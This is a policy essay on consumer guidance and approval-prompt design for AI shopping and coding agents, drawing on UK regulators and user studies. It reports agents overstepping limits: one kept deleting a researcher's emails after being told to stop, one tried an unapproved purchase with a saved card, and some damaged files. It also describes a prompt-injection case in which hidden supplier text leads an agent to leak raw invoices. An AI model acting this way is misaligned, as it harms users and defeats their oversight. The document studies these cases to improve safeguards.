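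The DRCF's *Call for Input* asked, among other things, what forms of redress exist for harm from AI, whether consumers trust them, and whether regulators should impose strict liability, which means liability without proof of fault. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, respondents generally wanted companies to share responsibility and consumers to have a simple way to complain. The respondents are not a representative sample of the public, but the DRCF found similar expectations among consumers, who expect human oversight to be real and able to change the outcome.

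### Advice from Which? and from security agencies

The consumer organisation Which? gives more practical advice about shopping. In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes recommends paying by credit card if possible, researching the retailer, checking its returns policy and shopping around. Section 75, a UK law, can make the credit card company liable for a seller's failures on items costing between £100 and £30,000. But Downes warns that nobody yet knows whether it applies to purchases made after an AI recommendation or within an AI platform. Using a credit card is still worthwhile, since it is unlikely to leave the buyer worse protected than a debit card.

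Downes wrote before Muse's UK launch, when fully autonomous agents were not readily available there, and most of her tips suit people who are doing the shopping themselves. Someone who compares prices, looks for discount codes, reads reviews and checks the returns policy has done most of the work that an agent is supposed to save. Few people would do all this for a weekly grocery order, though it makes sense for a washing machine. Her recommendation of Which?'s own product reviews, which she says chatbots can't draw on, may be useful but is also advertising.

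In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and allied cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance for organisations on securing agents. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four main practices: least-privilege access (giving an agent only the access it needs), rigorous monitoring, phased deployment, and mandatory human approval for high-risk actions.

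Three of these have close equivalents in the UK advice to the public. Least privilege corresponds to starting with limited access, phased deployment to starting with the most limited mode, and human approval to checking when the agent has to ask for approval. Monitoring has only a weak equivalent in reviewing an agent's permissions, which shows what the agent could do but not what it has done.

Organisations also have more power than consumers to act on such advice. Legal 500 recommends that a business using another company's agent specify in the contract which changes need its approval, who can suspend a feature, who pays to correct errors, and which records each side can see. A consumer can't negotiate any of this with Meta and can only choose from the settings it offers or not use the agent.

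### Where the advice falls short

The table compares the two sets of public advice on eight topics, most of them drawn from known ways that agents fail. The last column gives related points that UK regulators have raised with firms, or that others have raised with the regulators. These points come from accounts by Lewis Silkin, Legal 500, LBC and Downes, and from The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

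| Topic | ICO and CMA steps | Which? advice | Related points about firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks to avoid | None named | None named | The FCA asks firms whether they should accept payments instructed by agents |
| Error rates | Agents make mistakes; no figures | AI tools often make mistakes; no figures | The CMA suggests regular human checks |
| Irreversible actions | Not covered | Check the returns policy; pay by credit card | The ICO cites human approval for high-risk actions |
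| Prompt injection | Not covered | Not covered | The ICO warns that malicious instructions could spread across connected systems |
| Commercial influence | Check whether data is used for advertising | Shop around | The DRCF asks how firms will disclose commercial interests |
| Effects on others | Think before sharing other people's information | Not covered | The ICO expects the wider public to be able to control how Muse uses their data |
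| Keeping evidence | Not covered | Not covered | Some respondents to the DRCF want traceable logs |
| How to complain | Not covered | Retailers are responsible for their own agents; no procedure given | The DRCF asks how consumers can put things right |

The UK regulators clearly know about most of the problems that their public advice leaves out. One defence of the omissions is that firms should deal with these problems because users can't. People are also more likely to read a list of seven steps than a list of fifteen.

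This defence works fairly well for prompt injection. A user can't see text hidden in a web page, so a warning wouldn't help her spot an attack. She can limit the damage by connecting fewer accounts, which the regulators already recommend. But they list that step under the heading of data, so someone who doesn't mind a company having her information may see little reason to take it. She might think differently if she knew that a stranger could use her agent to get into the same accounts.

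The regulators also have an excuse for leaving out error rates, because developers hold many of the records needed to calculate them. The steps also name no tasks that suit an agent or that people should keep for themselves, which is harder to explain. Earlier in the same post, Malcolm gives a restaurant reservation as an example of a low-risk task where agents could bring real benefits, but a reader who skips to the steps will miss it.

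The steps also don't distinguish between actions that can be undone and actions that can't, though consumers do. The DRCF found that people worry far more about an unauthorised payment they can't reverse than about a bad café recommendation, according to Lewis Silkin. An agent's settings may not make this distinction either. Someone who lets her agent buy anything under £50 without asking has limited the size of each loss, but a non-refundable £45 ticket is still harder to put right than a £200 coat from a shop that accepts returns.

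The regulators advise people to check whether their personal information can be used to tailor content or advertising. This covers only part of the problem of commercial influence, because an agent could favour a partner's products without using any personal data. There is no evidence that Muse does this for its retail partners. Shopping around, as Which? suggests, is a reasonable check for a large purchase.

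The most serious omission is advice on complaints. The seven steps don't mention keeping a copy of the instruction or the approval prompt, how to challenge an agent's actions, or whom to ask for a refund. Some of this information exists elsewhere. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, for example, confirms that the rail company is responsible for its agent's refusal, but the traveller is unlikely to look in guidance for businesses.

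People can also report concerns about personal data to the ICO, which included its helpline number in its January press release on shopping agents. The seven steps leave the number out. The helpline wouldn't help the traveller with her ticket, because that isn't a data protection problem, but her companion could use it to report that an agent had passed his health details to a hotel.

First he would have to find out that this had happened. The steps are for people considering using an agent, so they protect him only if the traveller reads and follows them. Malcolm himself gives the example of an agent that goes through someone's contacts to send event invitations. Those contacts never chose to use an agent, and the advice doesn't tell them how to object.

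## What should neutral public guidance contain?

Guidance on AI agents is most likely to help if it lists the mistakes an agent tends to make and where to look for them. The usual warning, that AI can make mistakes, has had weak and mixed effects in experiments. Most of those experiments tested chatbots or simulated AI advisers, so applying their results to agents takes some guesswork.

### Do general warnings work?

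Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students received feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that favoured the other. Students who also saw ChatGPT's standard warning switched diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who saw no warning. Students usually kept their first diagnosis even without the warning, so there was little switching for it to prevent.

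The same warning also failed on people who had just read a misleading article, attributed to ChatGPT, about the economic benefits of tax cuts for the rich. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in total. A 174-word explanation of why AI gets things wrong lowered readers' trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their views. Correcting the article's claims did reduce that influence, and combining the correction with the explanation removed it.

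People may miss many errors even when a warning helps them spot some. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), people who saw a warning got better at detecting made-up content, but caught only 32% of minor fabrications and 57% of major ones. They were also no less willing to like and share the made-up content.

One general warning had a better result. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 US crowdworkers to answer questions, first alone and then with advice from a language model. The researchers arranged for half the advice to be wrong. Their disclaimer reminded people to verify the advice because the model might not know their full situation. They measured its effect with a ratio:

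$$\text{appropriate reliance} = \frac{\text{share of good advice followed}}{\text{share of bad advice followed}}$$

On logic questions from a law school entrance test, the disclaimer raised the share of good advice that people followed from 66% to 71% and lowered the share of bad advice they followed from 56% to 44%. The ratio of the two shares rose from 1.17 to 1.62, where 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. When the task was to estimate quantities from pictures, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio.

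The ratio also helps explain why telling people to be more sceptical can backfire. If someone becomes half as willing to follow any advice, both shares halve and the ratio stays the same, so the person avoids some bad advice but also rejects some good advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) told some participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of AI advice while classifying images. Across four small experiments with 131 people in total, this did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. Labels can have a similar drawback. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether or not the headlines were true.

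Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed this research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and concluded that general warnings are among the easiest measures to introduce and have the weakest effects. They also point out that a company that posts a disclaimer usually advertises the same product as reliable. People tend to stop noticing a message that appears on every answer, so any benefit may also fade. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility in their own study, which participants took only about ten minutes to finish.

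### Error rates and known weaknesses

An error rate gives people more to work with. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to classify tissue samples for a fictional disease with help from a simulated AI. The task was easy, but the AI was always wrong about one kind of sample. What the students read about the AI beforehand affected how often they got those samples wrong:

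| What the students read | Errors on the misleading samples |
|---|---|
| 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% |
| 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct | 20% |
| No figure | 29% |

The figures did not make students noticeably worse on the samples where the AI was right. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. This fits older research in which people rated a medical treatment as more effective when they read that it had a 50% success rate than when they read that it had a 50% failure rate. But the experiment is weak evidence for that wording, because the "20% wrong" group did not do significantly better than the "80% correct" group. It did do significantly better than the group with no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase.

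Their later experiments tested a general warning and got inconsistent results. In one experiment with 198 people, the warning cut errors on the misleading samples from about 30% to 17%. In another with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference while they were using the AI (32% errors with the warning and 35% without). People who worked without any AI made errors on only 4% of those samples.

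Knowing the error rate isn't always enough either. The students who received no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, fairly close to the true rate of 17%, yet they made the most mistakes by following it. Knowing which samples it got wrong would have helped them more.

In three experiments, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (*Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, 2023) told people which kinds of case an AI tended to get wrong. This could make the people and the AI more accurate together. People caught more of the AI's errors and relied on it more where it had no known weakness, a combination that general scepticism can't produce. Blanchard and colleagues call such targeted information promising, though they found few studies of it.

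People also adjust to errors they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. But people may not notice an agent's mistake until they read their bank statement or arrive at the station. Published error rates would have to provide some of the information they would otherwise get from seeing errors.

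### Does training help?

Courses seem to change how people talk about AI more than how well they resist its mistakes. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people played the part of a language model in training. They then rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, while a comparison group of 133 averaged 51.4. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

Two other studies found changes in behaviour, with important limits. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a short school workshop improved how pupils handled a language model in a science task. But the researchers tested the pupils only two days later, at one school, and did not assign them to groups at random. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, people with higher AI literacy checked more, but literacy had no significant direct link to harmful overreliance once the researchers accounted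 for habits such as checking.

People can still be misled by AI errors after a long course. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme. Those whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had none. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course made the errors less harmful.

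A leaflet is unlikely to make people good judges of AI when 20 hours of training did not. It should instead give them a few checks that require no expertise, such as comparing two dates.

### Supervising an agent

"Supervise your agent" is also too vague to be good advice. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People who read the agent's list of steps missed small errors with large consequences. In interviews and other early work with 12 people for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users often did not notice that they had stopped supervising properly, so telling them to pay attention won't help much.

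Supervision can still be worthwhile. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested web designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the tricks when they supervised an agent. But according to the paper, supervision also created new risks, because people had to divide their attention between the agent's plan and its actions on the screen.

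Evidence that looks convincing can make people less careful. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) followed 46 physicians who answered clinical questions alone and then with an AI. When the AI's answer came with a supporting citation, they adopted 77% of its correct advice, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted only 35% of its wrong advice, compared with 92% otherwise. The ratio that Bo and colleagues use fell from about 4.3 to 1.2. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some of the difference may come from how persuasive they already found the answer.

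For a person using an agent, a neat summary with a link to the booking is the equivalent of a citation. Guidance should tell the user to open the booking and should specify which lines to read.

### What the guidance should say

People need to know which tasks to hand over to an agent. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* were happy to delegate routine steps such as finding information, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that are hard to reverse. This is a sensible rule, and users can apply it by asking only whether they can easily check the result and whether they can undo it.

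| What to do | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | Compare prices; track a parcel; book a table with free cancellation | A mistake costs little and is easy to fix |
| Supervise | Order groceries; buy something returnable; claim a refund | A mistake costs something, but the user can spot it by checking a few details |
| Do the last step yourself | Buy a non-refundable ticket; delete files; send somebody's health details | Nobody may be able to put the mistake right |

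The boundaries will move as agents improve, though more slowly for the last row.

Guidance should state error rates as plain counts, such as "3 bookings in 100 were wrong", and name the most common type of mistake. A yearly figure would also help, because small error rates add up over many purchases.

Guidance should be equally precise about commercial interests. "We may receive commission" is too general because it applies equally to every recommendation. If the guidance says "This agent's developer earns commission from two of the five hotel sites it searches", users know which results to compare with prices elsewhere.

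Guidance should tie its advice on each permission to an event. For example, it could suggest that people turn off an agent's access to their card once they have received their tickets, and show where that setting is in each product. It should also tell users to ask anyone else involved which details the agent may share, since they can't change the settings in the user's account.

Finally, guidance should tell people which records to keep and whom to contact. In a case like the traveller's, the instruction, the approval prompt and the booking confirmation together show most of what went wrong. She should save the prompt before approving it, because it may disappear afterwards. Contact details for complaints are most useful with a deadline, because a right to change a ticket can expire within hours.

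### A sample for the traveller's booking

The text below puts this into practice. Its figures, dates and commission arrangement are invented, and the publisher would fill in the details marked by square brackets.

> **Booking a train or hotel with [agent]**
>
> This agent is good at comparing trains and filling in forms, and it usually gets bookings right. In tests in November 2026, it got 3 bookings in 100 wrong. Two had the wrong date and one had the wrong price.
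>
> When you ask, give the day of the week and the date, the latest time you can arrive and the number of rooms. Say whether you need to be able to cancel. Give the agent access to your card for this trip only, and don't connect your email.
>
> Before you approve, read the date, price, names and refund terms, and save a screenshot of the approval prompt. If the prompt leaves any of these out, check the basket. If the ticket is non-refundable, press "buy" yourself.
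>
> If someone is travelling with you, ask which of their details you can share. Tell the agent to leave optional boxes blank.
>
> The agent's developer earns commission from two of the five hotel sites it searches. Check the price on another site before you pay.
>
> Keep your request and the booking confirmation. If the confirmation and the agent's message differ, go by the confirmation. Then turn off the agent's access to your card at [setting].
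>
> If the booking is wrong, contact the rail company or hotel today, because you may lose the right to change it. If the agent didn't do what you asked, complain to [developer] at [link] by [date]. You can still complain if you skipped any of these steps.
>
> The agent was tested on 20 November 2026, and these figures expire on 20 May 2027. [Funder] pays for this page, and [publisher] takes no money from companies that make or sell agents.

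With this advice, the traveller would have had a good chance of catching the wrong date. Her approval prompt left out the date, and the advice covers what to do in that case. Following it would also have kept her agent from accessing the health note, as would following the regulators' seven steps.

Her companion needs a separate notice that doesn't assume he uses an agent. It could be very short: "If a business has details about you that you never gave it, ask where it got them. Someone's AI agent may have passed them on."

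The publisher should test the wording before releasing it. It could show people simulated bookings, some with a wrong date or price, and count how many wrong bookings they approve and how many correct ones they reject. If the text only makes people reject more bookings, correct and wrong alike, it has failed in the same way as the instruction to stay sceptical.

### What makes guidance neutral?

Neutral guidance can still say that one agent is worse than another. If both took the same test and one made twice as many mistakes, leaving this out would favour the worse product. A reader should be able to check a claim of neutrality against the page itself:

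- The publisher earns nothing from the sale or use of agents, and names its funders.
- The page gives benefits as well as risks, with figures for both where they exist.
- Every product takes the same test, and no company can pay for a better position.
- Each claim about performance gives the product version, the date and the number of attempts.
- Each figure has an expiry date.

Guidance should also include the benefits of AI, because exaggerated caution does harm too. The 46 physicians followed a good deal of bad advice, but their overall accuracy still rose from 70.8% alone to 82.6% with the AI. A page that reported only the bad advice would mislead readers, even if everything on it were accurate.

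A report of "no errors found" should always include the number of attempts, because a small test can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose a tester makes 100 bookings and finds no errors. If the agent's true error rate were 3%, the chance of finding none would be $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so the test can't confidently rule out a rate just under 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 bookings without an error.

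Reviewing the guidance once a year would be far too slow, because the best agent's score on the Remote Labor Index, the test based on real freelance jobs, rose more than tenfold in about 13 months. A reasonable rule would be to remove any performance figure after six months unless the publisher has repeated the test. The publisher should also check the text within two weeks of a major product update, a change in the developer's terms or the law, or a serious fault. These periods are a matter of judgement, but automatic expiry means that a neglected page loses its figures instead of displaying wrong ones. Old warnings can do harm too. Vicente and Matute cite a study in which people who saw a warning about bias became less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair.

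### Who should publish it?

Regulators have legal knowledge and public authority, can demand information from companies, and have no products to sell. But they are not entirely neutral about whether people should use agents. The CMA says it is committed to encouraging the use of AI, and DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026) presents consumer protection alongside support for the government's AI ambitions. A regulator that is negotiating with two companies may also hesitate to publish that one's agent fails more often than the other's.

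Consumer organisations are used to making such comparisons. Which?'s *I'm a consumer rights expert* draws on the organisation's own investigation of AI search tools, which found that the tools often made mistakes and sometimes gave risky advice. The main conflict of interest is that Which? also promotes its own product reviews, so it would have to keep the guidance free to read and separate from its advertising. Testing is also expensive, particularly if checking one claim about one agent takes 300 bookings.

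Standards bodies are better suited to deciding what everyone should measure. Without a common definition, one developer could count a hotel booking with the wrong number of rooms as an error, while another counted it as an ambiguous request. But standards usually take a long time to agree on, and the companies they cover often help write them. A standard could keep the same definitions for several years while the figures changed every few months.

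Developers know the most about their agents but also have the strongest motive to overstate what those agents can do. Blanchard and colleagues cite the US Federal Trade Commission's $193,000 penalty against DoNotPay for marketing a chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. Developers should explain their own settings, since they can best keep those instructions current, but they shouldn't write the comparisons between agents.

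The best arrangement is probably for a consumer organisation to run the tests and write the product pages, with public funding that doesn't depend on the results. Regulators would write the parts about rights and complaints, and a standards body would define the measurements. Developers would have to supply the facts that outsiders can't find out for themselves:

- how many purchases the agent made, how many were wrong and in what way
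- how often users complained, and how often they got their money back
- which businesses pay the developer, and whether payment can affect what the agent recommends
- which actions the agent can take without approval, and when that last changed
- what the agent remembers about users and other people, and how to delete it

Large developers could report error rates from millions of transactions, far more than any outside tester could run. But they could undercount errors, because many mistakes never lead to a complaint. The consumer organisation's tests would be too small to measure rare errors precisely, but they could detect that a developer had reported 1 error in 1,000 when the true figure was 1 in 20.

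A government-backed trust mark would be useful only if it helped people tell which AI agents were more reliable. The DRCF has asked whether such marks and standard disclosures would make people more confident in AI, but confidence is a poor measure of success. A mark could raise trust in every agent, just as a warning could lower it, without helping people tell reliable agents from unreliable ones.

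### Does guidance shift responsibility to users?

Detailed advice may shift too much responsibility from companies to users. If a page tells people to check the date, a developer may see less reason to put the date in the approval prompt, and may blame users who didn't look. The DRCF recognised part of this problem in its call for input, noting that placing the whole burden on consumers "may not be efficient", because consent requests and terms and conditions often require more interest and understanding than people have.

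Publishing guidance doesn't by itself shift legal responsibility. The CMA says a business is responsible if its agent does something illegal, and a warning to customers doesn't change that. Blanchard and colleagues describe a Canadian case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

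Some facts are also known only to the user. Unless the traveller tells it, a developer can't know that she meant Friday, that her companion would mind a hotel knowing about his health, or whether losing £45 would be an annoyance or would leave her short of money for food. The most a company can do is make it easy for her to state these things.

This suggests that the guidance should ask users to take a step only if they know or control something that the company does not. For example, it can ask them to say whether they need to be able to cancel, but not to make sure the agent is secure against hidden instructions. It can also ask them to open the basket if the prompt leaves out the date, but only as a temporary measure, because the developer could show the date. The publisher should report the omission to the developer and the regulator, and delete the tip once the prompt includes the date.

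## When should an agent have to ask first?

With an approval prompt, an agent asks for the user's consent before acting. These prompts protect people only if they read them, and people who see many prompts soon stop reading. Agents should therefore ask rarely, mainly about actions that are hard to undo, and leave the rest to controls that don't depend on anyone's attention.

### Ways to stop an action before it takes effect

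| Control | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | Any action the agent asks about, if the user spots the problem | Actions the agent takes without asking |
| Preview of the basket, message or form | Wrong dates, names, amounts and recipients | Errors the preview leaves out or the user doesn't recognise |
| Spending limit | Large losses, even while the user is asleep | Wrong purchases below the limit; harm that costs no money |
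| Narrow or expiring permission | Actions outside the agent's access, or after the task ends | Misuse of access the user did grant |
| Delay before execution | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes nobody looks for |
| Off switch | Further actions | Anything the agent has already done |

Consumer agents already combine several of these. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that Muse previews purchases and needs the user's approval each time. For other tasks, users can let Muse act without asking for a period they choose. They can also let it read their email without letting it send any.

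Spending limits are less common. In an FCA test shortly before Muse reached the UK, an agent bought nine small pizzas under a mandate that capped its spending per transaction and per month. Muse pays with the customer's bank card, which has no such cap built in, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which Dots use to pay for things, asks the user to approve each purchase with a fingerprint or Face ID. The payment network then issues a substitute card number with its own expiry date, as Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) explains. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and advance approval for chosen products, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*.

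A control on one payment route doesn't cover the others. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* says that a Dot can also use cards saved on shops' own websites, though it still needs approval. NZ Herald's *Should you trust an AI agent to buy your shopping* reports that in 2025 an agent from the AI company Perplexity tried to buy a tester's groceries with a saved card without asking her, and failed only because the card had expired.

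A delay makes an action reversible for a while. If the agent held the traveller's order for an hour, she could cancel the Saturday ticket, but only if she checked the order again. A cheap fare might also sell out in the meantime. Undoing an action may repair only part of the damage. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that a developer can restore deleted code, but a message the agent sent stays public.

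An off switch has to work even if the agent ignores an instruction to stop, so a reliable one cuts off the agent's access to the user's account. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her real emails anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

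### What people do with repeated prompts

The best usage data come from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than shopping agents do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approved were probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

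Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of this drop could be because testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

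An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic is making this check the default instead of prompts. Anthropic benefits when customers let its agent run longer, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

Many users turn approval prompts off. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February 2026 usage study, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. This rises to over 40% among users with roughly 750 sessions, who don't step in much more often to compensate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31 reports, including a few of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

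Scrutiny also seems to fade over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code for public software projects. They approved the code in 27.9% of their earliest reviews and 42.4% of their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so they weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the change, but the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code.

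*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A developer who treats it as a preference and has the agent stop asking may remove a safeguard that the user still wants.

### Can better prompts make people think?

An approval request that shows only the agent's next step can hide what went wrong in earlier ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The request looks fine because the user has approved the recipient and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

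They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 people, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
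| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. People did better with the last design than with the full log, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. They also decided faster with the last design.

These people caught far more bad requests than Anthropic's testers did, probably because half the requests they saw were bad. Almost every request in ordinary use is harmless, so real users are likely to behave more like Anthropic's testers.

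Letting people set their own rules for when an agent must ask may not help. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 60% of those seven. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. That group blocked only 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and usually said yes when the agent asked. They felt no less in control than the people who reviewed every action.

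Designers can also make people stop and think before they accept something. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment with 199 people in which such obstacles changed behaviour but made the system less pleasant to use. It warns that experienced reviewers may learn to get past them by typing meaningless text.

The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. People who had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who had to imagine changing one of its steps, but they didn't do significantly better than people who answered no questions. Participants rated answering both kinds of question as the most helpful, though the combination showed no clear benefit.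 Developers therefore shouldn't choose a prompt design because users say they find it helpful.

### A rule for placing prompts

An agent should ask when the expected benefit of asking is greater than the cost of interrupting. Let $p$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $L$ the loss that nobody can recover, $d$ the chance that the user would notice the error if asked, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is $pL$. If it asks, the user misses a share $1-d$ of the errors, so the expected cost is $p(1-d)L + c$. Asking is better when

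$$p \times L \times d > c$$

Suppose the agent makes errors 2% of the time, the user would notice half of them, and an interruption costs 50p:

| Purchase | Loss if wrong | Benefit of asking | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable ticket, £300 | £300 | £3 | Yes |
| Non-refundable ticket, £45 | £45 | 45p | Borderline |
| Booking, £5 | £5 | 5p | No |
| Returnable coat, £200 | £4 postage | 4p | No |

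With these figures, the agent should ask whenever more than £50 is at stake for good, whatever the price.

The 50p is a reasonable guess. Reading the most informative prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study took 33 seconds, which is worth about 14p at £15 an hour. The other 36p would cover the disruption to whatever the user was doing. Users also sometimes refuse correct actions. If they refuse 14% of correct bookings, as they did with that prompt, and each refusal costs £2 to sort out, this adds about 27p to the cost of a prompt.

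The value of asking depends as much on the chance that people notice an error as on the price. For the £300 ticket, $p \times L$ is £6, so a prompt that lets people catch 76% of errors is worth £4.55, and one that lets them catch 45% is worth £2.70. If people caught only 5%, as Anthropic's testers did after 50 prompts, asking would be worth 30p, and under the rule the agent would not ask about a £300 ticket. It would be better to remove the earlier prompts about trivial matters, since each one makes people less likely to catch an error when an important prompt appears.

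*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this way of thinking to research from the 1950s and 1960s on the value of information, meaning how much it is worth giving up to find something out before acting. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) applies a similar trade-off to agents, and treats a question as a greater burden if it is demanding or poorly justified.

In long tasks, the timing of earlier checks matters as well as the check at the final step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the later steps, and places checks to minimise the expected total time. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The model assumes the agent can redo the work, so it suits filling in a spreadsheet better than sending a payment.

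### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares asking with going ahead but leaves out refusing. If users would almost never notice a certain error, asking them to approve the action is useless, but the action may still be unsafe. A large payment to an unknown account, for example, may need to be blocked or checked automatically instead.

Small purchases can also add up. Asking about a £10 purchase is worth 10p, so an agent could make 30 such purchases without asking. One prompt covering all 30 would be worth up to £3, though people would probably check a long list less carefully. A monthly spending limit would cap the loss without a prompt. The rule also treats a £45 loss as the same for rich and poor people.

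The agent can't be the only judge of $p$. If hidden text on a web page has misled it into making a payment, it may be confident that the payment is right. The agent should have to ask before some actions, however confident it is.

The most serious gap is harm to other people. When the agent puts the companion's health note into the hotel's form, the traveller loses nothing. If $L$ counts only her losses, the benefit of asking is zero and the agent never asks. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checks before actions that affect people other than the user, and adding the companion's loss to $L$ would prompt such a check. But the traveller may not know that he would object, so she could easily approve sharing the note. She also has no right to accept the loss on his behalf. The agent should leave the optional box blank unless he has agreed. Leaving it blank does little harm, because the hotel doesn't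 need the information.

### Matching the check to the risk

Working out four quantities for every action would be impractical, so developers sort actions into groups. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, propose three tiers:

- Low-risk reading goes ahead under a narrow permission, and the system logs it.
- For medium-risk steps, the service that receives the request checks whether this agent may do this for this user.
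- Payments, deletions, messages to outsiders, changes to permissions and software releases need fresh approval from the person.

In the top tier, they want the prompt to show the exact action, the data involved and what led the agent to propose it. The user should be able to approve once, narrow the request, edit it or refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests also showing whether the action can be undone.

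The scheme is easy to explain to the public, but it puts some actions in the wrong category. Reading isn't always low-risk, since the traveller's agent found the health note by reading her email. And if every payment needs approval, the user also has to approve the £5 booking, which the rule would allow without asking. A small spending allowance would solve the payment problem if the user sets it separately from the budget for any particular purchase. As Tom's Guide says, giving an agent a $100 budget for a coffee maker doesn't give it permission to buy one.

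The middle tier could prevent more mistakes than prompts do. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed to buy a flight to Tokyo for next Tuesday for up to $1,500. A system that enforced those terms would reject a ticket for Wednesday without asking anyone. It would also have stopped the traveller's Saturday ticket, because she had said Friday. But they found no standard way to pass such terms from the user's request to the payment. Their proposal is also based on a review of existing work and was not tested on users.

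Claude Code already uses tiers. The agent can read files and edit within a project freely, while an automated check reviews riskier actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far. Anthropic says the check shouldn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

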